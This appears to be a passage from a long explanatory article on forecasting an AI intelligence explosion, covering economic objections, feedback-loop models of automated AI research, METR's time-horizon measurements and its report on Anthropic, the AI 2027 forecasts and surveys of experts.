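The economist John Quiggin makes a related argument in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), which reprints his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book under the subheading "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". In the review, he argued that people who work with computers mistake progress in their own field for progress in general, and that technology outside computing was advancing very slowly. His examples were that the average American spent more time in the car than a generation earlier, and that Quiggin's copy of the book took six weeks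 to cross the Pacific, about as long as it would have taken in his great-grandfather's day.

Quiggin (2026) bases his economic argument in *The singularity and the knife-edge* on the elasticity of demand, which measures how much more of something people buy when its price falls. If the price of computation halves and the elasticity is 1, people buy twice as much and spend the same. With an elasticity of 0.5 their spending falls by 29%, and with 1.5 it rises by 41%. Quiggin observes that the elasticity has been so close to 1 for decades that information technology's share of the economy has stayed roughly constant. If that share is 5% and productivity in the sector grows by 40% a year, the sector adds about two percentage points to annual economic growth, which is a large contribution but not an increasing one.

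Quiggin thinks AI could take over the economy if superintelligent agents arrive. In his second scenario, AI transforms fields such as coding and mathematics but leaves many others largely unchanged, investors lose most of the money they put into data centres, and the building boom stops. In November 2026 he found the second scenario slightly more plausible, but said no one could be sure.

This would not rule out an explosion in AI itself. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI, from broad ones, which are useful elsewhere in the economy. Only the narrow ones need to feed back into research, so AI software could improve at an accelerating rate without economic growth speeding up. With a return above 1, the loop also continues on a fixed stock of chips, even after investors stop paying for new ones. Quiggin's argument bears more on when the loop starts.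 Companies have not yet automated AI research and are spending heavily on computing power to do so. If revenue from customers is too low, that spending will fall and the start will be delayed.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* questions whether long-run averages can predict the economic effects of AI. Technologies such as electric power raised productivity quickly in each industry once they became good enough to be worth adopting there. If AI becomes worth adopting in many industries at nearly the same time, it could affect growth more than the history of computing suggests.

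### Experiments, chips and calendar time

The writer Kevin Kelly argues that even fully automating thinking would leave much of science as slow as before. In *Thinkism*, he imagines that an AI smarter than any human appears on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and asks what happens the next day. His answer is "not much". He argues that nobody, however intelligent, can work out how cells age from the existing literature, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Someone has to collect them through experiments, which take days, months or years in living organisms. Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone solves problems "thinkism".

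A reader replied that scientists increasingly experiment on computer models of the physical world, where experimenting and thinking are the same thing. Kelly had already argued that scientists have to check their models against the real system, and that the checking takes as long as the real system takes.

His argument works well against the claim that a superintelligence would cure ageing within days, but less well against an explosion in AI software, because AI researchers experiment on computers. 董 notes that they can run code immediately and measure a model's performance automatically, without the long waits of chemistry or biology. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Noahpinion, thinks that AI will master AI research as it has mastered competitive programming, because people can check its answers and give it thousands of rounds of practice. He estimates that an automated researcher,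 working around the clock at about ten times human speed, would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a person.

Patel's figure measures the researcher's work, not finished experiments. Training a large model takes weeks or months and many chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of models. If researchers already have to wait for chips, having 50 times as many ideas would mostly make the wait longer. However, better researchers might also choose better experiments, or learn as much from smaller ones. Economists have tried to measure how far researchers' work can substitute for computing power in experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

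Even without a shortage of chips, software improves one training run at a time, so it cannot follow the equation to infinity. If each new generation takes at least a month and doubles efficiency, a year allows at most 12 doublings, a gain of about 4,000 times.

A related obstacle is that AI may speed up only some parts of the work. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' examples, two necessary processes each use one unit of computing power. If AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient, the total falls from 2 units to 1.001, so overall efficiency less than doubles. Progress would come in a spurt and then stall until AI could improve the other process too.

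Extra researchers may also get in one another's way. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a paper by the economist Phil Trammell whose title states that "parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity" even after AI has automated research. In the feedback equation, halving both $\lambda$ and $\beta$ halves $d$ but leaves the return, and therefore the condition for an explosion, unchanged. In the example with $\rho = 1.25$, this moves the date of infinite efficiency from 3.9 years after automation to 7.5.

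The philosopher David Thorstad combines several of these objections in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that a claim of accelerating growth over a very long range needs unusually strong evidence, and that Chalmers and Bostrom have not provided it. His objections are that ideas get harder to find, one slow component can hold back a whole system, and machines must obey physical limits. He adds that exponential increases in computing power have often produced only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess and weather forecasting.

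Rising difficulty prevents an explosion only if it outweighs the effect of the extra researchers. Bloom and his colleagues' figures on chips imply a $\beta$ of about 0.2. With $\lambda = 1$, the return is about 5, far above the threshold, even though each doubling of density made the next one harder. Their figures for the whole American economy imply a return of only about 0.3. Because the rate at which ideas get harder to find varies so much between fields, the general finding that they do get harder cannot show whether AI research would lead to an explosion.

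Linear gains in performance are also compatible with acceleration. If each extra point on a test of ability makes an AI 10% more productive at research, ten points make it 2.6 times as productive, and twenty make it almost seven times as productive. Thorstad's demand for evidence is harder to answer, because measuring the return today covers only today's software. An explosion requires the return to stay above 1 through many further doublings, and nobody has data on those.

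### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues allow for AI that helps researchers without replacing them. They multiply three numbers: the return to research, the gain in research effort from a more capable AI, and the gain in capability from more efficient software. Acceleration sustains itself if the product, written $s$ here, is above 1.

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They tentatively estimate that each extra point must raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest that each point has raised productivity by around 9% since the launch of coding agents. That would put $s$ at about 0.6, and they think it has been rising.

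Two of the authors work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In a note on an earlier version of the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. One reason is that estimates of overall AI software improvement range from 3.5 to 10 times a year. Because growth compounds, the higher figure means progress is 1.8 times as fast. If nothing else in the calculation changed, this difference could lower the threshold from 15% to about 8%, just below the estimate of 9%. The available data therefore cannot show whether AI research is now above or below the threshold.

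A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. Suppose that new staff and chips alone would improve software at a rate $h$. The better software adds a further improvement of $sh$, which adds $s^2h$, and so on:

$$h + sh + s^2h + \dots = \frac{h}{1-s}$$

With $s = 0.5$, software eventually improves twice as fast as it would without the loop, and with $s = 0.6$ it improves 2.5 times as fast. In both cases the acceleration stops there. AI could double the speed of a company's progress and still leave it well short of an explosion.

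METR published a report on 5 November 2026, after eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. Its main result, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused this, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

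The result surprised some forecasters. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several serious limitations of the report that METR itself raised. Allowing for more kinds of uncertainty, METR put the speed-up at 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate general improvement. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it was. METR saw no major bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next twelve months, but was not confident of this.

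Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's researchers also disagreed among themselves.

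The companies' own measures give a wide range of answers because they count different things:

- **Code:** In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company says that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it added to its software in May 2026. This says little about who decided what to write.
- **Research work:** Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. It used its own models to make these ratings.
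- **Spending:** A chart from OpenAI, reproduced by Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's use of AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. This measures how much AI the researchers used, not what they achieved with it.
- **Staff estimates:** In informal polls, Anthropic employees said that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a faster employee does not make the whole company equally fast.

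If AI did 26% of the work instantly and did not affect the other 74%, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The reported speed-up of 1.9 is higher, which is plausible because AI also assists with the work that people lead. Researchers at Anthropic told METR that most of the gain came from such assistance. The share of work AI does on its own could therefore rise a good deal without a proportional rise in speed, because some of the benefit has already arrived. Noahpinion cites other reasons for caution. The technologist Ramez Naam finds from OpenAI's data that AI automates only short stretches of the research process, and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

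### How far the parameters move the date

The table shows the results of the feedback equation for the range of returns that Davidson and Houlden considered, with $\lambda = 1$. In the middle columns, the first doubling is assumed to take six months, which is close to the slower estimates of today's pace. In the last column, automation is assumed to make progress eight times faster immediately, which cuts the first doubling to about three weeks.

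| Return to research | 1,000-fold gain, first doubling in 6 months | Infinite efficiency, first doubling in 6 months | 1,000-fold gain, first doubling in 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9,000 years | never | 1,100 years |
| 0.8 | 12 years | never | 18 months |
| 1.0 | 5 years | never | 7.5 months |
| 1.2 | 3.1 years | 4.6 years | 4.7 months |
| 1.9 | 1.7 years | 1.8 years | 2.6 months |
| 3.6 | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.9 months |

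A return slightly below 1 can still produce very rapid change. With an initial eightfold jump and a return of 0.8, software becomes a thousand times more efficient in 18 months, although growth is already slowing by then. The size of the initial jump could matter more to people living through the change than whether the equation has a critical time. Above 1, a higher return makes surprisingly little difference. Tripling it from 1.2 to 3.6 shortens the time to a thousandfold gain by less than two years in the slower case and less than three months in the faster one.

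As in Chalmers's example, these times start on the day that AI can do all AI research, and forecasters have to estimate that day separately. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher is March 2028. thezvi says that a naive extrapolation from METR's report puts full automation less than a year away. Tasks that are hard to automate could delay it by many years. Progress toward full automation may also be gradual. In Davidson's 2023 model, as described in astralcodexten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of all jobs, weighted by their economic value, to being able to do them all.

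If the return is above 1 and the initial jump is large, the explosion lasts months, so nearly all the uncertainty about its date comes from not knowing when it will start. Noahpinion points out that halving the pace of AI progress would then move an explosion expected in 2028 only to 2030, and one expected in 2032 to 2037.

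## Extrapolations from measured AI progress

To estimate when AI will be able to do all AI research, forecasters measure what AI systems can do now, fit a curve to the results and extend it to a level they think is enough. Many start from the work of METR, which rates AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to try them and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. It then runs an AI system on each task six times, and reviewers check the runs for cheating.

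The next step is to fit a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the length of the task. Write $t$ for the time a person needs, $h$ for the system's horizon and $b$ for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Then

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

At $t = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is $h/4^{1/b}$, which is a quarter of $h$ when $b = 1$.

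A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, not to how long the system works alone. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so the system does not have an even chance on every 12-hour task. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the system always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

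Finally, METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

### Three doubling times from the same data

The slope of that line depends on where it starts. In January 2026, METR (2026) published these doubling times:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
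| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Which row to use depends on what explains the trend. Using 89 days assumes that whatever sped progress up in 2024 will last. *METR Time Horizons* casts doubt on this because companies have been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. It predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of computing power and can't keep growing so fast.

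The estimated trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably follow a slightly different trend, but it had also changed its testing software, which had a small effect, and fitted the two trends to different sets of models. Random variation between runs also contributed. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

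Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but that beyond 30 minutes the difficulty rises steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through this easier range between 2023 and the end of 2024, which may have made the speed-up look larger than it was.

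It doesn't seem to explain all of it. In METR's January table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, has a horizon of 320 minutes. Both are beyond the easy stretch, and the horizon doubled about every 3.7 months between them. This rate is based on only two models, each with a wide margin of error, but it is much faster than the seven-month average since 2019.

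*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the results depend on METR's figures for how long people take to complete the tasks, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, because people differ so much in how long they take. If every horizon were wrong by that factor in the same direction, the doubling time would stay the same, but the forecast date would move by about three and a half months if horizons double every 89 days, or almost eight months if they double every 196 days. METR may also have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

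### From 12 hours to a working month

METR gave Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, a horizon of 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, and

$$\log_2\left(\frac{167}{12}\right) \approx 3.8$$

so the horizon has to double 3.8 times. At 89 days each, that takes until January 2027, and at 196 days until February 2028.

If the doublings get shorter, with the first taking $D$ days and each later one a fraction $q$ of the one before, $n$ doublings take

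$$\frac{D\,(1 - q^{n})}{1 - q}$$

days. As $n$ grows, this approaches $D/(1-q)$, the same total as for any sum of shrinking doublings. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.6 and adds a working year of 2,000 hours as a second target.

| Doubling time | Working month | Working year | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days, constant | January 2027 | November 2027 | never |
| 196 days, constant | February 2028 | January 2030 | never |
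| 130 days, each 5% shorter | May 2027 | May 2028 | March 2033 |
| 130 days, each 10% shorter | April 2027 | January 2028 | August 2029 |
| 130 days, each 15% shorter | March 2027 | October 2027 | June 2028 |

In the last three rows, the date for a working month varies by only two months, while the date for an infinite horizon varies by almost five years. Even a perfect record of progress up to a working month would therefore leave the later date very uncertain. METR prefers a constant doubling time because an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola. This is evidence against strong acceleration, but if each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the change would be hard to detect in so short a series.

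The starting point is also uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. At 89 days per doubling, the trend would reach a working month in June 2026 if it started at 66 hours, and in April 2027 if it started at 5 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". The model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few failures from which to estimate the limit of its ability.

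When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its tasks. The January task set contained only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those, and the times for the other 26 were estimates. Anyone who uses this record to predict when AI will complete tasks that take a person a working month is extending the curve to tasks about ten times longer than the longest horizon METR could reliably measure.

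### Longer tasks and real research

Someone with a 167-hour task at work usually knows the project, talks to colleagues and has to decide what a good result would be. METR's tasks leave out most of this. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or a freelancer with no background on the project could do in two hours. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that this makes the results nearly meaningless for predicting automation. He also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that 50% success is a low bar, and that nobody has comparable data for 95% or 99%.

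METR accepts much of this. It reports that AI systems do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. It has tried to fill the gap with an expanded set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, reports the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Results were weaker on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

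OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) avoids the problem of artificial tasks by using figures on the company's own research. It estimates that agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in March 2026 and 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

These four figures allow a rough comparison with METR's. Fitting METR's curve to them, and treating each task as coming from the middle of its range, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. At this rate, the horizon would reach a working month around May 2029, more than two years after the date from METR's fastest trend. The date is later mainly because the starting point is lower. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 in February was about 14 times as high as this estimate for OpenAI's research in March.

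Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between forecasts and real work is growing. His evidence is that OpenAI's horizon for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend or AI 2027 implies. The rough fit puts this horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, but this is weak support for his claim because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the four figures. OpenAI's researchers may also have given the systems harder work as they improved, which would hide some of the progress.

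An average can also hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run its models. A trend in the average is therefore of little help in predicting when AI will be able to do the work it is worst at.

### Straight lines and the choice of scale

The graph of the Epoch Capabilities Index looks much less dramatic than METR's. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch finds that progress sped up in 2024, but since then the scores have risen in a nearly straight line, by about 14 points a year.

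The two measures are consistent. The index behaves roughly like the logarithm of METR's horizon, so steady progress on the index corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the horizon rose from about 3.5 to 214 minutes, or almost six doublings, while the index gained 24 points, or about four points per doubling. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every three and a half months.

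Whether AI progress is accelerating can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose three models, released at equal intervals, have horizons of 12, 24 and 48 hours and solve 80%, 90% and 95% of the tasks in some test. Progress is accelerating if measured in hours, because the second gain is twice the first. It is steady if measured in doublings, and slowing if measured by the share of tasks solved, which rises by 10 percentage points and then by 5.

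*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no one can settle which description is right, because that would take a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. Human working time doesn't solve the problem, because Fithian's result shows that equal steps in human time are not equal steps in difficulty for AI.

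Some dates are still meaningful despite this objection. For example, the date when AI will complete half of all month-long tasks is the same whether the graph shows hours, doublings or points. But the scale affects which curve looks natural to extend, and therefore which date a forecaster predicts.

Even on one scale, the trend depends on which models a forecaster includes. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times as fast as before came from the company's own version of the index. thezvi notes that the public models alone could show a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph several ways and found that a jump followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also matched the data quite well. This matters for dates because a jump brings all later milestones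 forward by the same amount, whereas faster growth brings distant milestones forward more than near ones.

Epoch AI also warns against generalising. It found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and companies can easily use reinforcement learning. It found no acceleration on another test, WeirdML V2, but had too little data from before the 2024 change in training methods to rule it out.

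### The AI 2027 forecast and its critic

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems that automate AI research in 2027 and soon become superintelligent. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland. None of them gave 2027 as their median date, but they argued that it was plausible and published a model to support it.

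The model estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do an AI researcher's coding about 30 times as fast and as cheaply. One of its two methods started from METR's 80% horizon, which it set at 15 minutes. Lifland set the horizon a superhuman coder would need at ten years, and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic set it at a month and a half. Both gave about a 40% chance that the horizon would grow exponentially and another 40% that it would grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last.

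The case for superexponential growth is stronger for AI time horizons than for population. An infinite population is impossible, but a system with finite ability could have an infinite time horizon, meaning at least a 50% chance of success on tasks of any length. Someone who can manage a two-year project, for instance, may need few new skills to manage a four-year one.

With $H_0$ for the starting horizon and $D$ for the first doubling time, the 10% rule gives

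$$H(t) = H_0\left(1 - \frac{t}{10D}\right)^{-6.6}$$

This is the curve that Johansen and Sornette derived for population, here with $d \approx 0.15$. It reaches infinity at $t = 10D$, whatever the value of $H_0$. If AI systems had started with a horizon of one second instead of 15 minutes, the formula would still give the same date.

The curve also makes the forecasters' disagreement about the required horizon matter much less. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, exponential growth reaches Jurkovic's threshold after 45 months and Lifland's after 73, while the 10% rule reaches them after 29 and 37 months. The forecast depends mostly on the assumption about acceleration, which is the part of the model with the least data behind it.

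In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique, pointing out that many different curves are superexponential. Two such curves, each with three adjustable numbers, could both fit METR's data closely, yet one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal also objected that every simulation started from a horizon of exactly 15 minutes, although METR's own estimates had wide margins of error, and that the code did not always match the published description.

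Lifland read the critique before publication. He disagreed about method but accepted some of the points and promised several changes to the description. He had already released a new version of the model that month, which addressed some of the objections. In the discussion that followed, a defender of the forecast answered the complaint that METR's tasks are too tidy, saying that the forecast's superhuman coder also had to handle messy work and that the model allowed for this, though perhaps not enough.

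A new model replaced the original at the end of 2025, but the problem remained. The new model includes a setting for how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon gets. When a reader set it to plain exponential growth, the model forecast that AI would not automate coding until 2042. titotal remarked that METR's exponential trend had held up for almost a year while AI 2027's superexponential growth had not appeared, and asked for more testing against data. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers' work. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) listed the dispute over superexponential growth among the "huge weaknesses" of using time horizons, and admitted that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough to show that AI can replace programmers.

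### How their dates have moved

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI automates coding in 2027, in the scenario |
| January 2026 | AI codes on its own in the early 2030s; superintelligence in 2034 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors think a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027 |

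The rows describe different milestones. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to choose. A superhuman AI researcher, which should come later, is an AI that the company would keep over both its human software engineers and its human researchers.

The January dates, which HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reports from *The Guardian*, followed a year in which Kokotajlo thought progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario. Three months later the dates moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cut their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5, a change that METR's measurements supported. Over ten doublings, a cut from 5.5 months to 4 brings the date forward by 15 months. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon he thought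 an automated coder would need from three years to one, but this was a judgement he made because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, it brought the date forward by another six months.

The November update came five days after METR's report on Anthropic. METR estimated an overall speed-up of 1.9 and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which implies a speed-up from AI of about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) disclosed in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

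They then kept only the simulations that matched the new figure. These gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Requiring the simulations to also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 gave later dates. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

All of these dates should be treated with caution because the model gave only a 4% chance to something that then happened. The few simulations that match what happened may be right about the future, or they may share whatever made the model wrong. A search for the cause reached no firm conclusion. The simpler extrapolations don't have this problem, but several of them rely on the same few months of data from Anthropic. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 would put the speed-up due to AI between about 1.2 and 2.6.

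thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can move its dates a great deal. The authors' own record bears this out. Within ten months, their expected date for AI that can code alone went from the early 2030s to 2027 or earlier.

### A hyperbola with a countdown

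In February 2026, Cam Pedersen turned the search for a date into a half-serious exercise. Pedersen, in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, collected five series: scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test for language models; the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that a dollar buys; the time between major model releases; the share of code written with GitHub's Copilot; and the number of research papers on "emergent" behaviour in AI. To each series he fitted a hyperbola,

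$$x(t) = \frac{k}{t_s - t} + c$$

where $t_s$ is the date of the singularity and $k$ and $c$ are adjusted to the series. He tried many values of $t_s$ and looked for the one that fitted best.

Pedersen fitted hyperbolas to five series, looking for the date $t_s$ at which each curve would reach infinity. Only the count of "emergent" papers had a finite best date, Tuesday 18 July 2034. For the other four, the fit kept improving as $t_s$ moved further into the future. A hyperbola that reaches infinity in the very distant future is almost a straight line over a few years, so a line was the better model for these series. If he had fitted one shared date to all five, the best would have been the latest date in the search range. Pedersen put up a countdown to the 2034 date, precise to the millisecond, and concluded that people's excitement was accelerating while the machines improved at a constant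 rate.

The joke is a good test of the method, but the conclusion about machines depends on his choice of scales. He took the logarithm of tokens per dollar before fitting, so a straight line on that scale means exponential growth. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100%, so they have to level off however capable the models become. The Copilot series had only two points, which a hyperbola of this kind can fit perfectly. A count of papers has no obvious upper limit, but it also rises when more people join the field or when a word becomes fashionable.

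A reader later noticed that three of the MMLU scores were wrong. Pedersen corrected them and reran the fit, but the date did not change, because those scores did not affect it.

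## Surveys of experts and the record of past predictions

Forecasters who extend a trend in AI still have to judge how long it will last and what level of ability is enough. Surveys collect such judgements from many people, and past predictions give some idea of how far to trust them. In most surveys, respondents estimate when AI will match or surpass people at their work, which could happen long before a Singularity, or without one.

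### The newest surveys and their questions

AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, published its latest survey of AI researchers in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. By publication, at least one answer was badly out of date. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that over 1,000 researchers took part, and that their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI claimed to have solved one that September. Mathematicians may need years to confirm the proof, but Todd adds that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

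In October 2023, AI Impacts ran a larger survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told them to assume that science continues without major disruption and to consider what would be feasible, not what companies would adopt. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047.

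AI Impacts calculated the year 2047 by fitting a probability curve to each person's answers, averaging the curves and finding where the average crossed 50%. This means 2047 is not the answer of a typical respondent, and the averaging can hide deep disagreement. If half of the respondents were certain of 2035 and the other half of 2100, the average would reach 50% in 2035 and stay there until 2100.

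The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists. It also surveys superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026 it asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for when it will happen is 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

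An 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with half of that chance falling before 2050, means only about a 40% chance by 2050. The experts' unconditional date for a 50% chance is therefore later than 2050.

By late July 2026, about 1,800 people on the forecasting website Metaculus had predicted when a "weakly general" AI would arrive, and their combined median was August 2028. To qualify, a single system must pass a text-based Turing test, do well on a common-sense reading test and the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn to play the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. About 1,900 people had predicted when a fully general system would arrive, with a median of October 2032. That system must pass a harder Turing test, score highly on tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a model car.

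| Forecast | Collected | What AI must be able to do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, tasks | October 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | October 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Beat a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
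| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, weakly general | July 2026 | Pass four tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, general | July 2026 | Pass four harder tests, one with a robot | October 2032 |

The definitions explain only some of the differences. Passing a fixed set of tests is much easier than beating top professionals at every desk job, so Metaculus's date should be earlier. But Metaculus's definition also requires a capable robot, which the Forecasting Research Institute's leaves out, and its date is still 18 years earlier. People who choose to forecast AI on a website may expect faster progress than economists and policy specialists do.

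Opinions within each group also vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts on the institute's 2025 panel put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81% or more, while another quarter put it at 30% or less.

The same panel considered a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days and outperforms any human software engineer. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that the experts gave it a 23% chance. That figure is a forecast of the panel's future opinion, because the institute asked what share of the panel would pick this scenario in 2030 as the closest match to the world. One respondent explained a low estimate by saying that "every job looks easy for those not actually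 doing it".

### One machine, two dates

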